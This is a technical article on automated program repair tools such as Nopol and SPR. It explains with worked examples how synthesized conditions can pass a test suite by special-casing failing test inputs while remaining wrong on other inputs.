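# Automated repair patches that special-case failing test inputs with synthesized conditions

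## How a patch can pass every test by singling out the failing one

Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and generate a patch, a small change to the source code meant to fix a bug. Many of these tools focus on conditions. They rewrite the true-or-false expression in an `if` statement, or they put a new `if` in front of a statement that used to run every time. Such a condition is called a guard because it decides whether the statement behind it runs. In condition synthesis, the tool builds the expression from values it recorded while running the program's tests.

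Repair tools usually have only the tests to guide them, so a tool can add a condition that is true for the failing test's input, false for nearly all other inputs, and unrelated to the actual mistake. The program then passes all its tests but still gives wrong results for other inputs.

### Repair from a test suite

A test pairs an input with a test oracle, which states the result the program should give for that input. Test-suite-based repair starts from a program and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails. *Nopol* (Xuan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a repair tool for Java of the same name, treats the passing tests as the specification of what the program should keep doing and the failing tests as the specification of the bug.

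The tool then uses fault localization to rank the program's statements by how strongly the pattern of passing and failing runs points to them. It makes a candidate patch at a highly ranked statement and reruns the whole suite. If any test fails, it tries another candidate or moves to the next statement in the ranking; if all tests pass, it outputs the patch. GenProg, which popularized the approach, creates candidates by deleting pieces of code and copying in others from elsewhere in the same program. Other tools, such as Nopol, use the test runs to work out when a condition must be true or false, then pass these requirements to a solver. SPR, a tool for C programs, combines ready-made patterns of change with conditions that it builds from values seen in the tests.

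This loop uses no description of the program's purpose beyond the test suite. Xuan and colleagues state that they assume the suite is good enough to model the program thoroughly. They point to the Apache projects, where a bug fix normally comes with a test that failed before the fix. This is good practice for developers, who also know what the code is for, but it may give a repair tool only one new data point.

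Researchers therefore distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch passes every test in the given suite, while a correct patch removes the defect for all inputs and adds no new one. A patch that is plausible but wrong on inputs outside the suite is called an overfitting patch, a term from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data and fail on new data. In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) also adopted machine learning's practice of using separate data for training and evaluation. They let the tools repair programs with one set of tests, then judged the patches with another set that the tools had not used. Most earlier evaluations had used the same tests for both. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that researchers before the 2015 study seldom used correctness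 as a criterion and instead counted the patches that passed.

Many more defects can have plausible patches than correct ones. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published results for GenProg, which had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, no reported patch was even plausible. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code, regardless of its output. The other 18 defects had plausible patches, but only 2 had correct ones.

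Running the tests shows whether a patch is plausible. No such procedure exists for correctness because there is no complete formal specification to check against, according to *Smart Contract Repair* (2019). Instead, people read the patch and compare it with the developers' fix. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) count a patch as correct if it is identical to the developers' fix or equivalent in behaviour, and they assume that the developers' fix is correct. Such manual checks are still customary. *CodeMechanic* (2026) sorts plausible patches into five grades, from those functionally identical to the developers' fix to those that break the intended function.

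### A discount at eight items

A shop gives a discount on orders of 8 or more items. The programmer got the threshold wrong and wrote this, with `q` for the number of items:

```
if (q > 10) applyDiscount();
```

The suite has three tests. An order of 5 items should get no discount, and orders of 8 and 12 should get one. The program gives no discount for 8 items, so only that test fails.

Consider three replacements for the condition, where `||` means "or":

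- `q >= 8`
- `q > 10 || q == 8`
- `q > 10 || q != 5`

All three conditions make the whole suite pass. The condition `q >= 8` is the shop's rule. The condition with `q == 8` gives the discount at the one order size in the failing test, but still not at 9 or 10. The condition with `q != 5` gives a discount to every customer except one who orders exactly five items, because any number above 10 also differs from 5 and the whole expression reduces to `q != 5`.

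| Items ordered | Shop's rule | Original code | `q >= 8` | With `q == 8` added | With `q != 5` added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | no | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| 5 (tested) | no | no | no | no | no |
| 6 and 7 | no | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| 8 (tested) | yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 and 10 | yes | no (wrong) | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
| 11 or more (tested at 12) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

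Rerunning the suite checks only three order sizes. Suppose no order exceeds 20 items. A condition on `q` gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the 20 possible sizes, and the tests fix three of those answers. The other 17 can be anything, so 2^17, or 131,072, different sets of answers pass the suite, and only one of them matches the shop's rule.

A tool's choice among these depends largely on which expressions it can build and which it tries first. A preference for short conditions would happen to help here, since `q >= 8` is the shortest of the three. But a tool that only adds alternatives to the existing condition has to choose between `q > 10 || q >= 8` and `q > 10 || q == 8`, which are equally long, and the tests give no reason to prefer either.

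Solving for the condition instead of searching for it may reduce overfitting but does not prevent it. In *Automatic Programming*, a review of the field, Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe overfitting as a serious problem of search-based repair in particular. They credit constraint-based tools with easing it, because these tools construct a generalization of the tests by symbolic analysis. Martinez and colleagues also found overfitting patches from Nopol, which uses a solver. In the discount example, the solver's requirements would be "false at 5, true at 8, true at 12", and all three conditions meet them. A solver guarantees that its answer agrees with the tests, but any generalization beyond them comes from the expressions it can choose from.

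### The look of a guard does not decide whether it is right

A patch that tests for equality with a number copied from a test can still be correct. Suppose the shop's discount started at 10 items instead, the code still checked `q > 10`, and the failing test were an order of 10. Then `q > 10 || q == 10` would be correct on every input, because 10 is the only order size that the code got wrong. The tool would have copied the failing input into the condition, just as it did before. The patch would be correct this time because the rule is different, but the tool has no information about the rule except the tests.

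The same thing happens with real code. In a function of Apache Commons Math, a Java library, that computes the logarithm of a factorial, a condition read `n <= 0` where the developers later wrote `n < 0`. On whole numbers the two differ at a single point, zero. Nopol added a guard equivalent to `n != 0`, which singles out that one value, and Xuan and colleagues judged the patch correct. (They had first added tests of their own, the original suite being too weak.)

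Null checks and zero checks are common conditions of this kind. Another bug in the library made a message builder crash when an optional part of the message was null, meaning absent. Nopol generated the same guard the developers wrote, `specific != null`. It tests for a single value because only that value causes the crash. In a function for the greatest common divisor, the original code tested `u * v == 0` to check whether either number was zero. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and wrap around when a product grows too large, so 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as zero and the test gives the wrong answer. The developers changed the test to `u == 0 || v == 0`, two single-value checks that cover only the intended cases.

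A guard can also look wrong and still be correct. One stopwatch class had a bug that overwrote its saved stop time, and the developers fixed it by checking that the watch was running. Nopol instead produced `stopTime < STATE_RUNNING`, which compares a time in milliseconds with a code number for a state. Martinez and colleagues explained why the two checks are equivalent. `STATE_RUNNING` is 1, and `stopTime` is −1 while the watch runs. When the watch is suspended, `stopTime` holds an actual clock time, which is much larger than 1.

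Recognizing that a patch singles out the failing test requires knowledge of the surrounding program, and even careful readers can make mistakes. For a bug in a percentile function, Xuan and colleagues reject the guard `sorted.length <= intPos` and accept `length <= fpos`. In their listing, though, `sorted` has exactly `length` elements and `intPos` is `fpos` converted to an integer, so the two conditions appear to be equivalent.

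### Incomplete fixing and regressions

A patch that is wrong on other inputs can have two different faults, which Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) distinguish in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* using three sets of inputs. I_bug contains the inputs on which the unpatched program is wrong, I_correct those on which it is right, and I_patch those for which the patch changes the program's behaviour. An ideal patch corrects the program's behaviour on every input in I_bug and breaks it on none in I_correct. The fault is incomplete fixing if the patch corrects only some of I_bug, and a regression if it breaks any of I_correct.

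In the discount example, I_bug is {8, 9, 10} and I_correct is every other order size. The outcome is yes or no, so changing it always fixes an input in I_bug and always breaks one in I_correct. (When there are more than two possible results, a patch can also replace one wrong result with another, and Yu and colleagues put those inputs in a separate subset.) The correct patch has I_patch = {8, 9, 10}, the same set as I_bug.

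For `q > 10 || q == 8`, I_patch is {8}. The patch breaks nothing but leaves sizes 9 and 10 wrong, so its only fault is incomplete fixing. It is also the worst case of incomplete fixing that Yu and colleagues name, in which there is a single failing test and the patch repairs only that test's input. The shop now handles one more order size correctly, but the only test that revealed the bug now passes.

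For `q > 10 || q != 5`, I_patch is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10}. Unlike the other wrong patch, this one repairs all of I_bug, but it also breaks six order sizes that used to work. The number of sizes the code gets wrong doubles from three to six, even though the number of failing tests drops from one to zero.

Yu and colleagues call a patch A-overfitting if it has only incomplete fixing, B-overfitting if it has only regressions, and AB-overfitting if it has both. The distinction mattered when they gave Nopol extra, automatically generated tests.

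### Three ways for the condition to be wrong

The sets describe how a bad patch changes the program's behaviour. Sorting bad patches by the kind of condition they contain is also useful, because different weaknesses in a test suite allow different kinds to pass.

**Special-case guards** check for particular values seen in the tests instead of the class of inputs on which the program is wrong. Both wrong discount patches do this, with `q == 8` taking its value from the failing test and `q != 5` from a passing one. Martinez and colleagues give the example of a failing test that handles a 2×2 matrix, for which a patch may force behaviour that suits only matrices of that size. In a Commons Math function that looks for two points enclosing a root of an equation, the developers changed `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0`. Nopol's patch was a guard `-1 == b`, because one of the test inputs always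 equalled −1 when the faulty code ran.

**Accidental conditions** relate program variables in a way that separates the given tests by coincidence. Suppose the discount code can also read `p`, the price per item in dollars, and the tests use 5 items at $20, 12 at $30 and 8 at $6. Then `q > 10 || p < q` passes the suite. It contains no test values, and a hurried reviewer might mistake it for a pricing policy. But it denies the discount to nine items at $20 and grants it to three items at $2, so the fix is incomplete and introduces a regression.

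Here too, a guard's form alone doesn't show whether it special-cases a test. In Apache Commons Lang, another Java library, one passing and one failing test executed the faulty statement in a text-conversion routine. The variables `start` and `seqEnd` were 8 and 8 in the passing test and 8 and 19 in the failing one. Nopol's guard, `start == seqEnd`, is identical to the developers' fix. The condition `seqEnd == 8` would have distinguished the two recordings equally well, but it would have been a special-case guard.

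**Constant conditions** are always true or always false. Putting `if (false)` around a statement effectively deletes it, and replacing a condition with `true` makes the code it guards run every time. No constant condition passes the discount suite, because the expected answers are "no" at 5 and "yes" at 12. Without the test at 5, `if (true)` would pass and give everyone a discount.

Patches that amount to deletion are common. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single modification that deletes functionality, as were 37 of 44 from RSRepair and 22 of 27 from AE, two related tools. They then built Kali, a tool that can only delete a line or block, fix an `if` condition at true or false, or insert an early return. On the same 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

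A test that checks too little permits this, as a bug in Commons Math shows. A function that should return an array of random samples crashed while storing a sample in the array. A Java version of Kali removed the storing statement. The function then returned an array of the right length with no samples in it, and the suite passed because the test's only assertion was that the array had length 1. Martinez and colleagues judged that removing a statement was the correct repair for another bug in the same library.

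## Nopol: conditions solved from recorded test runs

Nopol changes Java programs only by replacing the condition of an existing `if` or by guarding a single statement with a new condition, called a precondition. It works out what value the condition should have had in each test, then solves for an expression that produces those values. *Automatic Repair of Buggy If Conditions and Missing Preconditions with SMT* (DeMarco, Xuan and colleagues, 2014) introduced the tool, and Xuan and colleagues extended it and tried it on more bugs.

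### Forcing an answer

Nopol starts with the statements that have the highest suspicion scores. The score, called Ochiai, is the number of failing tests that run the statement divided by √(F × R), where F is the number of failing tests in the suite and R is the number of tests, passing or failing, that run the statement. In the discount program, all three tests run the `if` and one fails, so the `if` scores 1/√(1 × 3), or about 0.58. Only the 12-item test runs `applyDiscount()`, and that test passes, so the call scores 0 and Nopol skips it.

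When Nopol reaches an `if`, it reruns the failing tests with the condition forced to true, then to false, regardless of the variables' values. A forced value that makes a failing test pass is called an angelic value; DeMarco and colleagues imagine an omniscient angel setting it during the run. For the order of 8 items, forcing true produces the discount and the test passes. Forcing false changes nothing, so true is the angelic value. Different failing tests may have different angelic values, but if any failing test has none, Nopol moves on to the next statement.

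For an ordinary statement, such as an assignment or a method call, Nopol skips it and checks whether all the failing tests pass. If they do, adding a precondition that is false in those tests would also make them pass.

SemFix, an earlier tool for C programs, found the values it needed by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols in place of numbers and scales poorly to large programs. A condition has only two possible values, so Nopol can try both. Loops make this harder, because a condition that one test evaluates t times could need any of 2^t sequences of values. Nopol forces the same value every time within a test. This keeps the number of trials at two, but it misses repairs that need true on one pass and false on the next, which is why Nopol found no patch for one Commons Math bug.

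An angelic value shows only that the failing test would have passed if the condition had evaluated differently at that point, so the mistake may be somewhere other than the condition.

### The answers that the new condition must give

Once it has angelic values, Nopol runs the whole suite and makes a record each time a test reaches the statement. The record has two parts. C is the set of values that a condition at that point could use, and O is the answer that the condition has to give. The rule for O depends on the kind of patch:

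| | O in passing tests | O in failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changed condition | whatever the old condition returned | the angelic value |
| Added precondition | true, so the statement runs as before | false, so the program skips the statement |

Nopol then needs an expression, exp, for which exp(C) = O on every record.

C contains the numbers and true-or-false values that the program can read at that point. It also contains a null check for every visible object and the results of simple methods such as `size()`, `isEmpty()` and `length()`. These methods take no arguments, return a plain value and change nothing. Nopol's users list them by hand.

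DeMarco and colleagues illustrate the rule for preconditions with a function that extracts the folder from a file path by finding the last slash and keeping everything before it. With `/home/user/Path.java`, the slash's position, `index`, is 10 and the function works. With `File.java`, there is no slash, so `index` is −1 and the next statement crashes. If Nopol skips that statement, the function returns an empty string, which is the expected result. The precondition must therefore be true when `index` is 10 and false when it is −1.

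Nopol returned the condition `result.length() < index`. The string `result` is always empty at that point, so the condition is equivalent to `0 < index`, which matches the intended fix. But `1 < index` gives the same two answers and is just as short. With that condition, the code would return an empty string for `a/File.java` instead of the folder `a`.

The rule for preconditions can also be stricter than the tests. In a Commons Lang function that abbreviates strings, the developers' fix guards an assignment with `lower > str.length()`. In one passing test, `lower` is 0 and the string has 10 characters, so this guard is false and the program skips the assignment. The test passes with or without the assignment, but Nopol's rule requires the condition to be true because the test passed before the repair. No condition equivalent to the developers' fix can meet that requirement, and the solver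 ran out of time. When Xuan and colleagues dropped the requirement for passing tests, Nopol returned `lower >= str.length()`, which has the same effect as the developers' condition.

### Solving for the expression

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with unknowns, which may be whole numbers, fractions or true-or-false values, and either finds values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. Nopol has to turn its search for an expression into such a formula.

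It does so by making the structure of the expression the unknown. Suppose the shop's programmer had stored the threshold in a static constant, `LIMIT`, with the value 10, and had written the faulty condition as `q > LIMIT`. Nopol could then pose this puzzle:

```
line 1:  q
line 2:  LIMIT
line 3:  (line _) + (line _)
line 4:  (line _) != (line _)
```

The solver fills in the blanks with line numbers. An operator can take its inputs only from earlier lines that hold values of a suitable type, and the last line gives the condition's value. The line numbers must be the same for all tests, though the values on the lines change from record to record. For each record, the formula sets the input lines to the values from C and requires the last line to equal O. If the solver fills in line 3 with 1 and 1, and line 4 with 2 and 3, Nopol translates the result back into Java as `LIMIT != q + q`.

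The solver takes longer on larger problems, especially those with multiplication. Nopol therefore starts with one copy each of `<`, `<=`, `==` and `!=`. If the solver finds no solution, Nopol adds logical operators, then arithmetic, then further copies of each. It tends to find simple conditions first, but DeMarco and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible one.

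In the discount program, the records require false at 5 and true at 8 and 12. Comparing `q` directly with the available constants can't do this, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 1 and less than 10. With one copy of each arithmetic operator, several conditions can:

- `LIMIT - 1 <= q + 1`, which amounts to `q >= 8`, the shop's rule
- `LIMIT < q + q`, which amounts to `q > 5` and wrongly gives the discount at 6 and 7
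- `LIMIT != q + q`, which amounts to `q != 5`

All three satisfy exp(C) = O on every record .

### Why running the tests again adds little

After the solver finds an expression, Nopol inserts it and reruns the whole test suite. This run mostly rechecks what the solver has already established, whereas tools that guess candidate patches need such a run to reject the bad ones.

In a passing test, a replacement condition returns the same value as the old condition each time, so the program takes the same path as before. An added precondition is always true in a passing test, so the statement still runs. In a failing test, the new condition returns the values used in the forced run, which passed. Tests that never reach the statement are unaffected.

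Xuan and colleagues write that the final test run could be skipped if the encoding were proven correct. They keep it because there might be programming errors in the recording, the construction of the formula, the solver or the translation back to Java. The run may also cover executions missing from the solver's input, because their implementation collects only one runtime trace per test, even if the test reaches the statement repeatedly. But the run uses no new test inputs, so a condition that happens to fit the recorded values passes validation as easily as one that describes the bug.

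### Which numbers a condition can contain

Nopol can't easily generate `q == 8`, even though 8 is the failing input. The comparison needs an 8 that stays the same in every run, but the record contains 8 only as the current value of `q`.

Xuan and colleagues give Nopol two sources of such constants: static values already in the program, and the numbers 0, −1 and 1, which are common in bug fixes. Nopol can build other constants from these, such as 2 from 1 + 1, but each step needs another operator, and the solver tries small sets of operators first. The 2014 version had a broader option that collected every numerical literal in the codebase, but DeMarco and colleagues did not compare it with the short list.

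Nopol can therefore write a special-case guard when the test's value is already available or easy to build. This may not be rare, because test writers also often use 0, 1 and −1. One Commons Math bug concerned the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. The function should reject negative n but also rejected zero. In one passing test, n and k are both −1 and the function should throw an exception. In the failing test, both are 0 and the function should return 1. Putting the precondition `n == -1` in front of the exception makes both tests pass, but the function would then return 1 when n and k are both −2, instead of rejecting the input. Xuan and colleagues had to add tests before Nopol produced the correct condition, `n < MathUtils.ZS`, where `ZS` is a static constant equal to 0.

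When no suitable constant is available, the solver has to separate the records using the other values they contain. DeMarco and colleagues tried Nopol on Tcas, a 135-line program for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One function compares `bias` with `down_sep` and returns 1 if `bias` is larger. When the input `inhibit` is true, `bias` should be `up_sep + 100`, but the faulty code sets it to `down_sep`. Although the mistake is in this assignment, Nopol found angelic values at the `if` below it and replaced `bias > down_sep` with `up_sep != 0`.

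| `inhibit` | `up_sep` | `down_sep` | Test before repair | Required answer | `up_sep != 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0 | 100 | passes | false | false |
| true | 11 | 110 | fails | true | true |
| false | 100 | 50 | passes | true | true |
| true | −20 | 60 | fails | true | true |
| false | 0 | 10 | passes | false | false |

The two tests that require false happen to be the two in which `up_sep` is 0. The new condition doesn't use `down_sep`, though the function is meant to compare the two separations. The patch causes a regression when `inhibit` is false, `up_sep` is 5 and `down_sep` is 10: the original code correctly returned 0, and the patched code returns 1. The fix is also incomplete, because when `inhibit` is true, `up_sep` is 0 and `down_sep` is 50, both versions return 0 instead of 1.

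The authors write that the patch surprised them, but they still call it correct from the standpoint of test-suite-based repair because it passes all five tests. They note that these tests are not enough to distinguish it from the intended fix. Researchers would now call it plausible. It is also a borderline case between a special-case guard and an accidental condition. It singles out a value from two passing tests, as `q != 5` does, but the match is a coincidence because that value, 0, was already on Nopol's standard list. The intended fix needs the number 100, which would take a long chain of additions to build from 0, 1 and −1.

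*DynaMoth* (Durieux and Monperrus, 2016) describes a newer synthesis engine for Nopol that builds code by dynamic exploration. Its main purpose is to put method calls into patches, so it aims to widen the range of method results a condition can use, rather than the set of literals. More values in each record should make it possible to express more correct conditions, but also more that fit the records only by accident.

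### The percentile bug

Xuan and colleagues use a bug they label CM1 to show how missing tests lead to a bad condition. The function sorts an array of n numbers and returns its p-th percentile. It computes a position, `pos`, as p × (n + 1) / 100. It should return the largest number if `pos >= n`, but the code checked `pos > n`.

In the failing test, the array is {1, 2, 3} and p is 75, so `pos` is exactly 3. The check `3 > 3` is false, so the function reads `sorted[3]`. Java array indices start at 0, so the last element is `sorted[2]` and the program crashes. When Nopol forces the condition to true, the function returns 3.0 as expected, so the angelic value is true.

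Nopol produced the guard `sorted.length <= intPos` from the original tests, and the authors rejected it. After they added a test with the same array and p = 100, Nopol produced `length <= fpos`, which they accepted.

In the paper's listing, though, the two conditions are equivalent, and both match the developers' fix, because n is a whole number and `pos` rounded down is at least n exactly when `pos` is. Both are also true in the added test, where `pos` is 4, so that test can't distinguish them. (The paper mentions two added tests in one sentence, but the listing shows only one.) The added test could rule out a condition such as `pos == n`, which is true in the failing test but would let the code crash at p = 100.

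The printed example of an original passing test doesn't help because it never reaches the faulty condition. With the array {0, 1} and p = 25, `pos` is 0.75, and the function returns early.

DeMarco and colleagues had already repaired the same bug in 2014. With one failing test in a suite of 352 and no added tests, Nopol returned `pos >= n`, exactly what the developers wrote. That version used CVC4 instead of Z3 as its SMT solver, and the two papers count slightly different numbers of tests for the library, so the experimental setups may not have been identical. Still, CM1 is weak evidence that the original tests caused Nopol to produce a wrong condition. The result fits better with the solver having several equivalent expressions to choose from and the authors misjudging one of them.

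### The guard on −1

Nopol added the guard `-1 == b` in the function that looks for two points around a root. This guard is certainly wrong, and Xuan and colleagues blame a test input that was always −1.

That doesn't fit Nopol's rule that an added precondition must be false in failing tests. According to the reported figures, two failing tests and no passing tests ran the patched statement, so `-1 == b` was false in every record the solver had.

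The explanation still fails if we treat the patch as a changed condition. The developers' change from `>=` to `>` matters only when `fa * fb` is exactly zero, where it changes the result from true to false. The failing tests need false in this mode too. The paper also says that the −1 corresponds to "the number of rows", but this function has no rows. Another bug in the paper's dataset does concern the rows of a matrix, so the remark may belong to a different patch.

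The rule suggests a simpler explanation. There were no passing tests, so any expression that was false in both failing tests would do, including plain `false`. Nopol could build one by comparing the variable `b` with −1, which was on its standard list. On these tests, the guard has the same effect as deleting the statement. DeMarco and colleagues had warned in 2014 that a constant is enough to repair a condition unless passing tests cover the opposite value. The later paper, however, says that the two failing tests gave a non-trivial specification.

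The guard was probably equivalent to `false`, judging by the published figures, although it looks like the clearest case of Nopol hard-coding a test's value.

### Twenty-two bugs

Xuan and colleagues evaluated Nopol on 22 bugs from Commons Math and Commons Lang, 16 with a wrong condition and 6 with a missing precondition. Nopol found a patch for 17, in 25 seconds on average. Two of the five unrepaired bugs are described above. For the third, forcing the condition sent the program into an endless loop. The fourth needed a fix that called a method with an argument, and the fifth needed one that used the length of a string that was null in a test.

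The authors judged 13 of the 17 patches correct. These are the other four:

| Function | Developers' condition | Nopol's patch | Failing and passing tests that ran the patched statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline value at a point `v` | `v < knots[0]` or `v > knots[n]` | precondition: `v <= -1`, or `knots.length != v` and `n < v + 1` | 6 and 2 |
| Two points around a root | `fa * fb > 0.0` | precondition: `-1 == b` | 2 and 0 |
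| Replacing text in a string | `text`, `repl` or `with` is null, or `repl` is empty | precondition: `with.length() == 0` | 2 and 4 |
| Package name from a class name | `className` is null or empty | changed condition: `className.length() == 0` | 1 and 36 |

Every number in these patches is 0, 1 or −1, so none of these numbers had to come from a test. The spline patch has an accidental condition that compares `v`, a position on an axis, with the number of knots, whereas the developers compare it with the positions of the first and last knots. Nopol doesn't list array elements such as `knots[0]` among the values it records, so it probably couldn't have produced the developers' condition. The text-replacement patch uses the length of `with`, while the developers' condition uses the length of `repl`.

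One of the patches judged correct also checks a different variable from the developers' fix. In a function that escapes special characters, the developers guarded a statement with `escapeForwardSlash`, while Nopol used `escapeSingleQuote`. The two patches are equivalent only if the program always sets both options to the same value. One failing and one passing test ran the statement, so the tests could hardly have established that it does.

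Only five of the 13 correct patches came from the developers' original test suites. For five other bugs, including CM1, the authors first added tests because the original suite was too weak. For the remaining three, they split long tests into smaller ones with one check each, which Nopol needs because it collects a single trace per test. They also added tests for the spline bug, but that patch was still wrong.

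Elsewhere the paper reports four bugs with added tests instead of five, and nine correct patches from the existing tests instead of eight. Counting the first CM1 patch as correct would produce those figures, though the paper doesn't say this was done. Either way, about half of the 17 patched bugs had a correct patch without new tests.

The bugs also suited the tool, because the researchers searched the projects' histories for small commits in which developers had changed or added an `if` condition. Every bug was therefore known to be fixable that way. The researchers chose not to report a repair rate because a percentage would be meaningful only if the sample matched the difficulty of such bugs in general, which they consider impossible to achieve. The results are an even weaker guide to performance on Defects4J, a benchmark of 357 Java bugs that were not selected for having condition fixes.

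The test suites were often too weak partly because few tests ran each patched statement. The programs had a median of about 1,700 tests each, but a patched statement was run by a median of one failing test and four passing ones. The other tests never reached the statement, so they did not constrain its condition.

A larger number of passing tests doesn't guarantee a correct patch either. The bug in the package-name function had 36, more than any other patched bug, but Nopol still replaced the null check with a check for an empty string. The patched program crashes when the name is null, which the original code handled. Evidently none of the 36 tests used a null name, and one that did would have ruled out the patch.

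## SPR: conditions built from values seen in the tests

*Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* (Long and Rinard, 2015) describes SPR, a tool that repairs C programs. SPR chooses a place and a kind of change, works out which branch the program should have taken there, and only then looks for an expression that makes the program take that branch. Its core search takes all its constants from values seen in the tests, which Nopol can rarely do. It compares a variable with a value that the variable held while a test was running, so `q == 8` is one of the easiest conditions for it to write.

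### Four ways to insert a condition

Long and Rinard call the kinds of change transformation schemas. Four of them contain a blank, `abstc` (for "abstract condition"), which SPR fills in later:

```
tighten a condition:    if (C)   becomes   if (C && !abstc)
loosen a condition:     if (C)   becomes   if (C || abstc)
add a guard:            S        becomes   if (!abstc) S
add a guarded exit:     S        becomes   if (abstc) return; S
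```

The guarded exit can also be a `break` or a jump to another place in the function. In all four schemas, the program behaves as before while `abstc` is false. The remaining schemas, which have no condition to fill in, initialize a block of memory, replace one variable, function or constant with another, or copy a statement from elsewhere in the program.

SPR applies the schemas to the 200 statements it considers most suspicious. It favours statements that many failing tests and few passing tests run, and that run late in the failing tests. It first tries changing existing conditions, then inserting `if` statements. The order matters because SPR stops at the first patch that passes the suite. *Staged Program Repair in SPR* (Long and Rinard, 2015), an earlier technical report, explains that one search for branch values can cover many separate patches, so trying conditions takes little computation.

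### Finding the branch values

For each failing test, SPR first runs the program with `abstc` always false, which reproduces the failure. It then reruns the test with some of the values changed to true. Unlike Nopol, SPR can use a different value each time the program reaches the condition. There are too many possible sequences of values to try them all, so SPR tries at most 11 per failing test. The last makes every value true, and the other ten change values near the end of the run. Long and Rinard chose these sequences because, in every defect in their benchmark, the program took the wrong branch either the last few times or every time.

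According to the formal definition, SPR takes the previous sequence, turns its last 0 (false) into a 1 (true) and discards everything after that. Any evaluation beyond the end of the sequence gets a 0. If the program evaluates the condition four times in each run, SPR tries 0001, 0010, 0011, 0100 and so on, which is counting in binary. The tenth sequence is 1010 and the eleventh is 1111. Under this rule, SPR can make the last one, two or three values true, but not the last four out of twenty. (The paper's prose describes the step differently, as flipping the last non-zero value, so the actual program may follow another rule.)

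If none of the sequences makes the failing test pass, SPR abandons that schema at that location without trying any conditions. More than 99% of its attempts end this way.

Otherwise SPR reruns the tests and, each time the program evaluates `abstc`, records the value of `abstc` and the current values of the variables. The value of `abstc` comes from the successful sequence in failing tests and is always false in passing tests.

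C programs evaluate `C || abstc` from left to right and stop if `C` is true. When SPR loosens a condition, a passing test that already satisfies the old condition therefore leaves no record and does not affect the choice of a new one.

### The conditions SPR can write

The core condition space contains `v == const` and its negation, `!(v == const)`, for every variable `v` and every value `const` that `v` held in some record, from either a failing or a passing test. The space has no other constants, no "less than" or "greater than", and no comparisons between two variables.

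SPR counts how many records each condition matches. It runs the whole test suite with each of the 20 conditions with the highest counts and returns the first that passes. A condition doesn't have to match every record, because some programs produce the right output whichever branch they take. For one PHP defect, the correct condition matched all but one record. Nopol's solver would have rejected that condition, as it rejected the developers' guard in the string-abbreviation function.

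The version for real C programs also tries conditions that already appear in the same block of code. The formal definition doesn't include plain true and false, but this version evidently tries them too, since some published repairs contain them.

### The discount example

Suppose SPR gets the discount program, with its three tests and `q` as the only variable. Tightening `q > 10` can't help, because the condition is already false for 8 items and needs to be true. Loosening it gives:

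```
if (q > 10 || abstc) applyDiscount();
```

The 8-item test fails when `abstc` is false and passes when SPR makes it true, so SPR records "q = 8, true". It records "q = 5, false" for the 5-item test. It records nothing for the 12-item test because `q > 10` is already true.

SPR therefore has two constants, 8 and 5, and four conditions:

| Condition | Value at q = 8 (should be true) | Value at q = 5 (should be false) | Records matched |
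|---|---|---|---|
| `q == 8` | true | false | 2 of 2 |
| `!(q == 5)` | true | false | 2 of 2 |
| `q == 5` | false | true | 0 of 2 |
| `!(q == 8)` | false | true | 0 of 2 |

The two conditions that tie for first place produce the two wrong patches, `q > 10 || q == 8` and `q > 10 || q != 5`. Both patches pass the suite, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking ties, so SPR returns whichever it tries first. SPR can't return a correct patch from this schema, because no single equality or inequality is true at 8, 9 and 10 and false at every smaller size.

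Adding tests changes which wrong patch SPR can return:

| Order sizes tested | Conditions that pass the suite |
|---|---|
| 5, 8, 12 | `q == 8` and `q != 5` |
| 5, 8, 9, 12 | `q != 5` |
| 3, 5, 8, 12 | `q == 8` |
| 3, 5, 8, 9, 12 | none |

The test at 9, a second failing test, rules out `q == 8` but not `q != 5`, which matches all three records. Adding a passing test at 3 instead rules out `q != 5` but not `q == 8`. With both tests added, `q == 8`, `q == 9`, `q != 3` and `q != 5` each match three of the four records and fail the remaining test, so SPR finds no condition.

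Long and Rinard write that it would be straightforward to add the comparisons `<`, `<=`, `>=` and `>`. SPR could then write the shop's rule, `q >= 8`, but this would tie with `q > 5`, which is wrong at 6 and 7, whether SPR used the original three tests or all five. An additional passing test at 7 would resolve the tie in favor of the correct rule. One at 6 would rule out `q > 5` but also supply the constant for `q > 6`, which is wrong at 7.

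The correct condition is available here only because a test happens to use the threshold value. If the failing tests had been orders of 9 and 10, SPR would have had neither 8 nor 7 as a constant and could not have written the rule, even with comparisons.

### The same search on a PHP bug

One of SPR's correct repairs came from the same schema. The bug was in the PHP interpreter's code for constructing a `DatePeriod` object from either three arguments or a single string. The interpreter distinguished the two cases by checking `if (isostr_len)`, where `isostr_len` is the length of the string. A call with the single argument `NULL` produced a string of length zero. The interpreter treated this as a call with three arguments, used a pointer it had never set, and crashed.

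SPR had one failing test and 6,974 passing tests. It loosened the condition to `isostr_len || abstc`, where `abstc` is a placeholder, and found that the failing test passed if the last value of `abstc` was true. The variable `isostr`, a pointer to the string, was never 0 in the failing test's records. It was always 0 in the passing tests' records, because calls with an ordinary string already satisfied `isostr_len` and left no record. SPR therefore replaced `abstc` with `isostr != 0`.

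The developers replaced `isostr_len` with `isostr`. The length is always zero when the pointer is zero, so the two patches are equivalent.

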